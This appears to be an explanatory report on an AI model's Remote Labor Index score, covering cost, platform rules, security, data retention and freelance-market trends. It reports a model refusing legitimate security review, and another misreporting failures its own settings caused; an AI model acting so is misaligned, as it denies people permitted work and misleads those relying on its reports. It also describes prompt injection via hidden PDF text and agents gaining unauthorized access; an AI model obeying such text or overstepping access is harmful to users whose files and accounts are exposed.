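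*GDPval* used unlabeled deliverables to avoid this problem, but the experts could sometimes guess where they came from. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Unlabeled images and videos may be easier or harder to identify than text. Removing the labels would be difficult on the Remote Labor Index anyway, because evaluators need to know which deliverable is the reference.

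### Is one professional's work a fair standard?

The professional's work is a useful standard because in most cases a client paid for it, which shows that its quality was acceptable to the market. But how hard the standard is for an AI model to meet depends on how good the freelancer was. The freelancers also chose which past projects to offer, and may have picked their best work.

Some professionals also delivered more than the brief required. The evaluation software displays special notes for fewer than 20 projects, and some of these are instructions to ignore such extras. This removes an unfair advantage where the team noticed one, but it can't correct for a freelancer who did unusually good work.

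Comparison with a reference also leaves it unclear how to score work that is somewhat worse than the professional's but still acceptable to a client, because it fits neither the failing score of 1 nor the passing score of 2. In *GDPval*, new experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a professional, and they most often judged GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker. In another 23% of ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better. If many of Fable 5's failures were similar, clients might accept more than 15.8% of its work.

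It is also unknown how well a second professional would do. Two good designers can produce very different logos from the same brief, and an evaluator who has just seen one might reject the other. Human freelancers might therefore score well below 100% on the index. METR had maintainers review the original human fixes along with the AI's, which gives a human baseline. The Center could get one by hiring new freelancers for a sample of projects and mixing their deliverables with the AI's, without telling evaluators which were which.

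## What stands in the way of using Fable 5 for real freelance work?

The main obstacle is that Fable 5 failed about five projects in six, and a client can't tell in advance which ones it will complete. The client has to check every deliverable and still pay someone else to do most of the projects. On a typical $200 project, using Fable 5 this way probably costs more than it saves. Real clients also need someone who will ask about unclear instructions, make revisions, protect their files and take responsibility for mistakes, which the Remote Labor Index doesn't test. Fable 5 makes more sense as a tool for freelancers who correct its drafts.

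### Checking the work

At a success rate of 15.8%, a client has to check 6.3 deliverables on average to find one that is good enough. The index's evaluators took 11.4 minutes per deliverable in 2025. At that pace, each success would require 72 minutes of checking.

Most clients would need longer than the evaluators to check the AI's work. Evaluators could compare it with the professional's finished version and stop at the first serious flaw. A client has no such version and has to look through the whole deliverable before accepting it. Many clients also hire a freelancer because they lack the skill themselves. A homeowner can see that a picture of a bathroom is ugly, but may not notice that the floor plan has a wall in the wrong place.

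Checking is quickest when failures are obvious. If a client needed five minutes to reject bad work and an hour to approve good work, checking would take an average of only about 14 minutes per project at a 16.1% success rate. But more capable models tend to make less obvious mistakes, which take longer to find.

A low success rate also makes checking errors more harmful. Suppose a client accepts all of the good work but also mistakenly accepts 5% of the bad work. Out of 1,000 deliverables from Fable 5, the client would accept 161 good ones and 42 bad ones, so about a fifth of the accepted work would be bad.

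Clients can't yet rely on another AI to check what Fable 5 delivers, because the Center's automated judge passed far too much bad work. Newer models' work needs checking too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Does it pay to try the AI first?

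Suppose a client gives each project to Fable 5 and hires a freelancer only if the result is unacceptable. Let *P* be the freelancer's price, *s* the AI's success rate, *a* the cost of running the AI and *k* the cost of checking its work. The expected cost of a project is:

*a* + *k* + (1 − *s*) × *P*

Hiring the freelancer immediately costs *P*, so trying the AI first saves money only if:

*a* + *k* < *s* × *P*

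For Fable 5, the right-hand side is about $32 for a project at the median price of $200 and about $100 for one at the mean price of $632.60. If the client's time is worth $60 an hour, 11.4 minutes of checking costs about $11, which leaves roughly $20 to run the AI on the median project.

The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project but has not published the average amount spent. The Center says Fable 5 needed a limit above the default $50 for most projects to finish without reaching it. Taken literally, this means that at least half of the projects would have used up $50, which is already more than $32. Trying Fable 5 first would then lose money on most projects at the median price. At the mean price, it could either save or lose money.

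The calculation depends on several assumptions. Some of them make the AI look better than it is:

- The client never accepts bad work by mistake.
- Waiting costs nothing, although a failed attempt could delay the freelancer's start by up to a day.

Others make the AI look worse:

- A failed deliverable is worthless, even as a starting point for the freelancer.
- The freelancer always succeeds, and the client spends no time checking the freelancer's work.
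- Freelancers still charge what they did when they completed the projects. Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust the prices for inflation, and most of the projects with a known date are up to five years old.

The calculation also assumes that Fable 5 is equally likely to succeed at every price, which could be wrong in either direction.

A client who knew which projects suited Fable 5 could do much better. At a success rate of 50%, the client could spend up to $100 on the AI and the checking for a $200 project without losing money on average. The published results don't give success rates by type of work, but a company that often commissions the same kind of project could measure its own by running Fable 5 on old projects and comparing the results with the finished work it already has.

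Later models have made trying the AI first more attractive. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a successor to Fable 5, gives Remote Labor Index scores for four newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how these scores change the calculation.

| Model | Automation rate | Maximum for AI and checking, $200 project | Maximum for AI and checking, $632.60 project | Project price needed to justify spending $150 |
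|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $32 | $100 | about $950 |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | $36 | $113 | about $840 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | $42 | $132 | about $720 |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | $43 | $135 | about $700 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $83 | $261 | about $360 |

Running the models has also become cheaper. Fable 5.1 had the same basic token prices as Fable 5, but Anthropic charged less for input the model had already processed, which agents re-read constantly. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, Anthropic estimated savings of 25% on typical work and up to about 45% on work that relies heavily on agents.

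Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5. Re-reading a million tokens costs $0.20, compared with $1 for Fable 5. Fable 5.2 also has a higher success rate, so it could plausibly save money on many ordinary projects, but this depends on its total cost per project.

### What the test leaves out

The projects in the index have unusually complete instructions. The professionals who had already done the work supplied the briefs and input files, and the researchers asked them for anything missing. Real clients write their instructions before the work begins and often leave out something important. A freelancer would ask what size the logo should be or which of two contradictory measurements is right, but an agent that guesses may spend hours on the wrong version.

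When Upwork's researchers built a test from real job posts, they first had experienced freelancers judge whether each post contained enough information for someone to do the job as written.

In real work, a client could also tell Fable 5 that the ring's prongs look poorly made and give it another day to revise them. The index doesn't include this contact with a client, so it may miss some of what the model can do as well as some of its weaknesses. But each revision costs money and requires another check.

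The benchmark also differs from real freelance work in the software used. The Center gave its agents mostly free programs, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects whose files were in proprietary formats that their viewer could not easily display. An architect's client may require files from a particular commercial program, with layers and names that match the rest of a building project. A deliverable that looks right but doesn't work with the client's existing files may be of little use.

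A client who opens Fable 5 in an ordinary chat window also lacks the professional software and the AI critic used to get the 15.8% score. The client can expect similar results only if someone builds and maintains a similar system.

### What do freelance platforms allow?

Upwork allows freelancers to use AI. In its guidance for them, Upwork (2023) recommended being open about AI tools and noted that clients can encourage or restrict these tools in the contract. It also told freelancers to check that AI-generated content is original and that the tool's terms permit its use.

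Upwork's later rules made some of this more explicit. Freelancers must not pass off AI-generated content as their own original work, particularly if the client has prohibited AI or the content infringes someone else's rights, according to *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS*, a summary by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions.

In July 2026, Upwork also introduced terms for a trial in which invited users could connect AI agents to their accounts. ConductAtlas' *Upwork Privacy Policy*, a record kept by a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, summarizes the main conditions:

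- Agents may read information and draft proposals, job posts and messages.
- They may not move money or finalize contracts, which the user has to do on Upwork directly.
- Content that an agent generates must carry a disclosure label.
- The user is responsible for everything the agent does.

Upwork now offers a connection to Claude, with similar limits. According to Upwork's guide, Claude can find jobs, draft proposals and submit finished files for a client's review. But it prepares most actions as drafts for the user to approve, and only a person can accept an offer or approve a payment.

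Fable 5 can't run a freelance business on Upwork by itself, because a person has to hold the account, accept each contract and take responsibility for the result. That person could let the model do nearly all of the work, but would have to be honest about it, and some clients would refuse or expect a lower price.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

A client who hires a freelancer has some protection against bad work. On Upwork, clients can put the payment for each stage of a project in escrow and approve its release after reviewing the work. Anthropic charges for tokens whether or not the work is good, so a client who uses Fable 5 directly pays for failed attempts too.

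A freelancer who uses Fable 5 takes on the risk of its mistakes. A wrong dimension in a floor plan could lead to an expensive order for furniture that doesn't fit, and the client would blame the freelancer. The freelancer therefore has to understand the work well enough to catch such mistakes, which limits how much an unskilled person could earn by reselling the model's output.

A client who buys a logo generated entirely by AI may also be unable to use copyright to stop others from copying it, because US copyright law requires a human author. A human designer's contribution can change this, but the client needs to know which parts the designer made and which the AI made.

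According to ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service*, users must also cover the cost of certain legal claims that arise when Upwork trains AI on content they submitted. These include copyright and privacy claims by third parties, so freelancers could be liable if their work contains a client's photographs or other protected material.

### Can an agent be trusted with a client's files and accounts?

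Some news summaries of Fable 5's score list security and slow, multi-step processes as obstacles to practical use. Neither the Center's post nor The Decoder's report on it makes either point. Security is still a problem for client work, because an agent that operates a computer can do more damage than a chatbot that only writes text.

In the index's tests, each agent worked in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the tester's own, with copies of files and no access to clients' accounts. A real project may require a login for the client's website, online store or advertising account. An agent with that access could, by mistake, delete a page, publish a draft too early or expose customers' details.

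Files can also contain hidden instructions meant for AI agents, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, someone could use white text on a PDF's white background to tell any AI that reads it to send the other files in the folder to a certain address. A person wouldn't see the text, but an agent reads it along with the real instructions and may obey it. The risk is greatest when the agent handles files from strangers, as freelancers often do, and can also send messages or use the internet. Fable 5's score doesn't show how well it resists such attacks, because the index measures only the quality of the deliverables.

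Agents can cause harm even without an attacker. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions three incidents, reported by the company on July 30, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The incidents occurred during cybersecurity tests, so they don't show how often an agent would do this while editing a video. But they show why an agent's access should be limited by technical means, not only by instructions.

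The user can reduce the danger by giving the agent copies of the files and a temporary account with few permissions and no saved passwords, and by approving anything it sends or publishes. Upwork's restrictions on payments and contracts follow the same principle. Each precaution takes time, though, and a person who has to approve every step can't leave the agent to work alone for a day.

### Thirty days of stored data

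Using Fable 5 also meant letting Anthropic store a client's material. When the company released the model, it began keeping all requests and answers for at least 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic said it would not train new models on this data and would log any access by its staff.

Anthropic wanted the data to detect misuse. A sophisticated cyberattack may be spread over many sessions and accounts, so each request looks harmless on its own. The use of stolen login details is also hard to notice without a record of how the customer normally uses the model.

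Many businesses had zero data retention contracts, under which Anthropic would not store their data. The new rule overrode those contracts, according to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* by the market research firm Forrester. AWS's *Data retention* explains that customers on Amazon's cloud service could not use Fable 5 until they agreed to share data with the model's provider.

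The rule is a problem for freelancers because the files often belong to someone else. A designer who has promised to keep an unreleased product secret may break that promise by uploading pictures of it to any outside service, and a stored copy adds to the risk. Upwork's guide advises users not to share sensitive or confidential details with Claude unless it is appropriate.

Anthropic has since partly reversed the policy. The new policy, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the data in customer-controlled cloud infrastructure, where automated systems check it for misuse. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, many in regulated industries such as banking, and planned to introduce it in stages from the fall of 2026. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successors without data retention.

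Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page updated in November 2026, still lists 30 days as the default retention period for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The temporary exception mainly helps large companies. It is for eligible customers' own internal business applications, so a freelancer working on clients' files probably won't qualify. But the retention rule applies only to the models on that page. Opus 5.5, which outscores Fable 5 on the index, isn't listed, so a customer can use it and keep an existing zero-retention agreement.

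### False alarms and sudden withdrawal

Fable 5's safety classifiers can also interrupt legitimate work. Most freelance projects have little to do with hacking or biology, but web development sometimes involves security, and the classifier Anthropic added in July flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng describes one such case in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). His team wanted to check its own open-source program for security flaws, but Fable 5's safeguards flagged the request and would have handed it to a less capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did part of the review and then refused to continue. The team finished it with two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, whose weights anyone can download.

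A freelancer hired to secure a client's website could easily have the same problem. Anthropic later reduced false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards by 60% with changes that came with Fable 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Fable 5.2 still sends flagged requests to older models, but security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions on some of Anthropic's other models.

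Customers can also lose the model altogether, as they did for 18 days in June 2026. A freelancer with a deadline in that period would have had to switch to Opus 4.8, which completed about half as many projects on the index. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic included it in most paid plans only until July 7, then charged subscribers for it separately through usage credits.

Keeping a second model ready is a sensible precaution, and easier now that several models score higher than Fable 5 did. But a set-up that works well with one model may need new instructions and more testing with another. Customers can avoid a sudden withdrawal by choosing a model with downloadable weights, though the results may be weaker.

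### People and agents working together

Many of these obstacles matter less when a skilled person supervises the model. The best evidence on freelance work comes from Upwork's researchers, who tested how much one round of human feedback improves an agent's results.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *UpBench* from 322 real Upwork jobs with fixed prices. They deliberately chose simple, clearly defined jobs, such as data entry, translation, financial planning and small programming tasks. For each job, an experienced freelancer wrote 5 to 20 criteria for judging the work. A job counted as completed only if the agent met every criterion marked critical or important. When an agent failed, a freelancer explained what was wrong and the agent tried again.

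| Model | Completed on first attempt | Completed after feedback | Share of retried jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The agents did not retry every failed job, so the rates after feedback are slightly lower than they could have been. If Sonnet 4 had retried all its failures at the same success rate, it would have completed about 54% of the jobs.

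Feedback raised Sonnet 4's completion rate from 68% to 84% in web, mobile and software development, but only from 56% to 60% in engineering and architecture. This may be because a programmer can often describe a fault precisely enough for an agent to fix it, whereas fixing a technical drawing may mean redoing most of it.

Some of the improvement may come from the second attempt itself, since agents sometimes succeed on a job they failed before. The agents also worked with the freelancers' criteria, which most real clients would never write down. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that such criteria don't fully capture taste, polish or communication with the client. Upwork earns money when people hire freelancers, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI works best with human help.

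As with trying the AI first, a round of feedback on a failed draft saves money on average if it costs less than the chance of rescuing the job times the freelancer's price. At the rescue rates in the table, the limit for a $200 job is between $36 and $47, which has to cover both the expert's time and another run of the agent. That is enough for a short review but not for several hours of expert work.

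If one round of feedback also fixed a fifth of Fable 5's failures on the Remote Labor Index, its success rate would roughly double, to about 33%. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the index's projects are much harder than Upwork's simple jobs and Fable 5 had already corrected some of its mistakes in response to an AI critic. But a human expert would notice faults that the critic missed.

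Yi and colleagues also use a simple model to compare the options. If a finished job is worth *V* to the client, a method with success rate *s* and cost *c* has an expected net value of *s* × *V* − *c*. A more reliable but more expensive method is better when *V* exceeds the difference in cost divided by the difference in success rate.

Suppose Fable 5 costs $60 per project, including checking, and succeeds 15.8% of the time, while a freelancer costs $200 and succeeds 95% of the time. The freelancer costs $140 more and is 79.2 percentage points more likely to succeed, so hiring the freelancer is better if the work is worth more than $140 ÷ 0.792, or about $177. Anyone willing to pay $200 presumably values the work at more than $177.

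In this model, the more valuable the work, the stronger the case for hiring a person, whereas in the earlier calculation a higher price favored trying the AI first. The earlier calculation assumes that the client notices a failure and hires someone else, so trying the AI first can save more on an expensive project. Yi and colleagues' model assumes that the client loses the value of the work. Trying an agent on an important project therefore makes sense only if there is time to check the result and replace it if it fails.

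Fable 5 can help freelancers even on projects it would fail. The index's median price divided by its median working time of 11.5 hours is about $17 an hour. At that rate, spending $50 on Fable 5 is worthwhile if its draft saves the freelancer three of those hours, after subtracting the time spent checking and correcting it. An agent that traces the apartment plan correctly but designs an ugly bathroom could save that much time and still fail the project on the index.

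Upwork (2026) reports that the volume of professional services in which experts use AI in established fields grew by 72%, while earnings rose by 22%. These figures don't prove that AI made freelancers more productive, since the most skilled and ambitious may also have been the first to adopt it. Upwork is also promoting the opposite arrangement. When a company's AI agent reaches a part of the work that needs a person, it can now post a job on the platform, look for a suitable freelancer and prepare an offer.

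## Does the score mean that AI can do 16% of remote work?

No, the score means that Fable 5 completed about 16% of 240 selected freelance projects. The share of all remote work that AI could do may be lower, because the index leaves out most work that involves dealing with other people, or higher, because it leaves out writing and gives no credit for a draft that needs a few corrections. On other tests of paid work, Fable 5's results range from 3% to 79%, depending mainly on the kind of task and the grading method.

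### Projects, hours and jobs

The automation rate gives every project the same weight. The longest project in the index took 450 hours and counts for 0.4% of the score, the same as a simple logo. Mazeika and colleagues put the professionals' total at just over 6,000 hours, so the longest project alone makes up about 7% of the working time. Fable 5's 38 successful projects could therefore represent much more or much less than 16% of the hours.

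The mix of projects also differs from what clients buy. The team posted one job for each eligible category, regardless of how many such jobs Upwork had. To compare the index with Upwork, they had a language model sort the names of Upwork's categories into software, research and writing, and everything else. They note that a larger share of Upwork's jobs are in software than the category names suggest. AI models are good at coding, so weighting the projects by demand would probably have raised Fable 5's score.

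The Decoder's headline about 16 percent of "freelance jobs" is nearly right if a job means one commission, as it often does on Upwork. Most people, though, use "job" to mean a position with many continuing duties. Mazeika and colleagues considered classifying the projects with O\*NET, a US database of occupations, but decided against it because O\*NET describes employees' long-term responsibilities rather than self-contained projects.

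Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on the index would not mean that AI had automated whole professions. The agent gets one set of instructions and never has to consider a company's policies, processes or strategy. They expect progress to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

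Suppose AI could take over 16% of the hours in every remote job, at no cost and with no need for checking. Each worker could then produce about 19% more (1 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.19). Employers might cut 16% of their staff, or keep everyone and get 19% more work done. Their choice would depend on how much more of the work they wanted at the lower price, which a test of AI models can't measure.

The effect on employment could also be delayed and then sudden. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, summarizes a theory by the economist Philip Trammell, who argues that automation has a large effect only once AI can do most of the tasks in a sequence. Until then, a person still has to do the steps in between. If Trammell is right, employment could change very little at a score of 16%, and the score could still be an early sign of a large change.

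### The work that the index leaves out

The paper's list of the index's 23 categories includes none from four of Upwork's 12 major groups: writing, sales and marketing, customer service, and IT and networking. Half of the listed categories are in design and creative work or engineering and architecture.

Some of these selection rules removed work that is probably harder for an agent. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires clients or a team, categories made up mostly of open-ended contractor roles, and work on a client's live systems, such as testing a website. They acknowledge that an AI that completed every project in the index might still do worse than people at the work they left out. Scale Labs also lists incomplete coverage of the digital economy as a limitation.

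The exclusion of writing had the opposite effect, because AI could already do much of it. A simple formula shows how much the missing work matters. Let *w* be the share of remote work that resembles the index, and *x* the share of the remaining work that AI can do:

share of all remote work = *w* × 15.8% + (1 − *w*) × *x*

If a quarter of remote work resembles the index and AI can do none of the rest, then AI can do about 4% of all remote work. If it can do half of the rest, the total is about 42%. No one has measured how much remote work resembles the index or how much of the rest AI can do, so the score alone is weak evidence of the total.

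### Failed work can still be useful

The best argument that 16% understates what AI can contribute is that even a failed draft can save a professional time.

Suppose that all projects take equally long, and that Fable 5's failed drafts save the professional a fifth of the time on average. The total saving would be:

15.8% + 84.2% × 20% = 32.6%

That is about twice the automation rate. But if checking and discarding the failed drafts added 5% to the professional's hours, the total saving would be only 11.6%.

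The evidence suggests that drafts often help when a skilled person works with them. In Upwork's tests, agents that retried failed jobs after one round of feedback succeeded on about a fifth of them. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *In demand skills 2026* (2026) summarizes a later Upwork report in which agents' results improved further when people gave input several times. Those were mostly simple tasks, however, and no one has published a similar test of Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index.

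### Fable 5 on other tests of paid work

The AI training company Mercor has run Fable 5 on the original public tasks of GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, and on its own extension of the test, whose tasks developers have not seen. Artificial Analysis has built a harder test of office work, AA-Briefcase, whose projects last several weeks and involve thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

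The table compares these results with the Remote Labor Index and two tests from earlier sections. The working times are averages for people.

| Test | Type of task | Grading | Fable 5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, original public tasks | Office documents, spreadsheets and slides; about 7 hours | Method not given by Mercor | 78.6% |
| GDPval, extended by Mercor | New tasks of the same kind | Method not given by Mercor | 65.3% |
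| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law; about 2 hours | AI judge with a list of criteria | 43.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks, many of them scientific | Pass or fail, by verifiable outcomes | 22.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly multimedia projects; about 29 hours | People accept or reject the whole deliverable | 15.8% |
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting several weeks | Share of tasks that meet every criterion | 3% |

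**The type of task** explains much of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. When Brand and Burnham reviewed the two tests in February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the index, even though the official versions are graded similarly and the figures usually compared count a tie in the AI's favor. GDPval mostly requires research and writing, and a typical deliverable is a single document or spreadsheet. A project in the index may require a video, the 3D models used in it and several pictures, all of which must match.

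In 2025, the best model on GDPval did as well as the professional about 47% of the time, while the best agent on the index completed 2.5% of the projects. Windfall Trust gave a different explanation that year, attributing the gap partly to vague instructions in the index and detailed ones in GDPval. This is unlikely to be the main reason because, as Brand and Burnham point out, both tests give the model all the information it needs and little else, whereas APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files that the agent has to sort through.

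**The grading rule** can change a result just as much. Suppose each task has 15 criteria and a model has an 80% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score is 80%, but it meets all 15 criteria on only 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%, of the tasks. A model can therefore lead AA-Briefcase and still complete almost no tasks in full. According to The Decoder, the stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that they could find only by combining several sources.

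The Remote Labor Index also requires the whole deliverable to succeed, but its evaluators can overlook a small fault that a client would accept. This makes it less strict than a rule that fails any work missing a single criterion.

**Familiar tasks** are a third reason for the differences. OpenAI published 220 GDPval tasks in 2025, so developers have been able to train models on them or adjust models until they did well. Mercor's results suggest that this matters:

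| Model | Original tasks | Extended test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |

Of the five models, Fable 5 scored lowest on the original tasks and highest on the new ones. The new tasks may be harder, but that would not explain why the other models lost about twice as many points as Fable 5. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks are written as if from a date that has since passed, so a model can look up what happened. This is another flaw in GDPval, but it is too small to account for the drop. Familiar tasks are less of a problem for the Remote Labor Index because 230 of its 240 projects are private.

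The GDPval figures also need careful reading because the test has several versions. OpenAI's official 74% came from human expert graders, and it can't be compared directly with the scores on Mercor's leaderboard. In Artificial Analysis' GDPval-AA, an AI judge compares models with one another, without the professionals' work. The resulting Elo ratings rank the models but don't measure how often any of them matches a professional.

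GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam and Fable 5 passed 22.0%, although Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many Remote Labor Index projects as GPT-5.5. Safety classifiers often interrupted Fable 5 during the exam, but its pass rate was only slightly higher on the tasks it completed alone, so the interruptions may not fully explain why it scored lower than GPT-5.5.

Yiyou Sun, one of the exam's creators, explained in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* that they built the exam to check forecasts that agents would surpass people at almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. Neither model came close to that level.

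### Could later models do Epoch AI's work?

Epoch AI tested newer models on work that its own staff do regularly. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the criteria for an employee's work.

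The researchers still considered every task a failure, because they would have rejected or returned the work if an employee had submitted it. Both models would therefore have scored zero under the Remote Labor Index's rule, even though the same deliverables can be 65% successful by another measure.

The criteria a model misses can matter more than those it meets. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who relied on its report would have drawn a false conclusion, however well the rest of the experiment went. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one.

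The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Hong and colleagues also warn against taking 65% to mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, since the remaining criteria may be the hardest.

Their result has two limits. They removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The Remote Labor Index left out writing for a similar reason. A test that drops work once AI can do it will understate how much AI can do overall. They also used only 11 tasks. A model that succeeded 20.8% of the time, as GPT-6 Astra did on the Remote Labor Index, would fail all 11 about 8% of the time.

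A second round in November included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the group's overall measure of AI ability. Fable 5.2 fell short of this one office's standard even though it has completed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### How commentators read the score

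Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks tests like this one will show how AI affects employment. He asks what will happen to online work when the score reaches 80%. He expects people to find new tasks that AI can't do, but perhaps too few to replace the work they lose. He is betting that AI's economically useful abilities will grow faster than people's comparative advantages over it, and that companies with few or no employees will take over parts of the economy.

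A person's comparative advantage is the work they give up the least to do. People can have one even if AI is better at everything, as long as there isn't enough computing power for AI to do all the work. People would then still have work, but it might not pay well. Windfall Trust describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do nearly all valuable work and wages fall toward the cost of the computing power that could replace workers.

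Clark's argument compares how quickly AI learns to do existing work with how quickly people move to new work. The index can track only the first, because its projects are a fixed set of past commissions.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that new kinds of work might not protect people from automation for long. Calculators replaced people who did arithmetic, but could not do the jobs those people took next. An AI able to do all current remote work would probably have general skills, so it could learn new jobs as they appeared. This argument is plausible for an AI that scores near 100% and was not merely trained for the test. It is weaker at 16%, because an agent can reach that score by being good at a few kinds of project.

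The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that continued progress at this speed could have major implications for knowledge work, and that companies were already attributing significant layoffs to AI. A company's explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to falling sales. The newsletter also describes the projects as representative of remote work across the economy, which goes further than the index's own documentation. The center's post on the results similarly presents the trend as a direct measure of how fast remote work is being automated, but this is true only for the kinds of work in the index.

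Scale AI introduced the index by asking whether AI can automate jobs. It chose freelance projects because they come with a clear brief and a price, so they show clearly what an agent can do alone. These qualities make the projects suitable for a test, but also unlike most jobs.

### What happened to freelancers in 2026?

Freelancers' earnings and the number of jobs clients post are separate evidence from the score, because they depend on what clients choose to do. Clients can replace a freelancer with AI that does worse work, or hire a freelancer who uses AI to work faster.

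The most detailed study, a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers through nearly 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), which summarizes the paper, reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

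In those categories, freelancers' education, job history, ratings and profiles also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. Demand moved toward cheaper freelancers. One explanation is that clients see less difference between an expert and a beginner when both can use AI. If so, AI can reduce experts' earnings without completing any projects on its own.

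More recent figures show larger declines. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, reports that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. The median project in the Remote Labor Index, at $200, is in that range. Vollna, a company that tracks job posts, found fewer posts in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, with writing down 32%, IT and networking down 27% and translation down 20%. Of these three categories, the index covers only translation.

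Entry-level posts on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market, so their share of all posts fell by about an eighth. This fits the idea that AI replaces simple work first. But a decline across the whole market could also come from a weak economy or changes on the platform.

More freelancers may also be competing for the work. In a survey of 2,400 skilled knowledge workers in the United States, Upwork found that the share who freelance rose from 28% to 38% in a year. With more people looking for projects, the average freelancer could earn less even if AI had no effect on demand.

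A more positive finding comes from *In-Demand Skills 2026*, a report for Upwork by Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu (2026). The most sought-after skills were the same as in the previous year, and they included graphic design, one of the largest categories in the Remote Labor Index. However, the unchanged list does not show that the amount of work was stable, because every skill on it could have lost work at the same rate.

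OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. But Huxiu reports that in early 2026 the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production grew 90% while the average income per contract fell 13%. The two findings may cover different projects. OpenAI and Upwork also benefit if people believe that AI creates freelance work.

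Almost none of the decline in the first half of 2026 can be due to Fable 5, which was available for only three days before July. Researchers could look for its effect by comparing later demand in the categories where it does well with demand in those where it fails, but they would first need its success rate in each category.

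## How fast has the best score risen, before and after Fable 5?

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% with Fable 5 in July 2026, and to 41.3% with Fable 5.2 in November. On average it doubled about every three months, but it grew by only about a third between July and late October, then nearly doubled in less than three weeks.

### The record scores

The table lists the successive best scores. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

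| Agent | When the score appeared | Projects completed | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Late October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Manus 1.6 Max | Before July 2026 | 7 | 2.92% |
| Opus 4.5 | Before July 2026 | 9 | 3.75% |
| Opus 4.6 (Claude Cowork) | Before July 2026 | 10 | 4.17% |
| Fable 5 | July 1, 2026 | 38 | 15.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | September or October 2026 | 43 | 17.92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | By October 22, 2026 | 50 | 20.83% |
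| Opus 5.5 | By October 22, 2026 | 51 | 21.25% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 99 | 41.3% |

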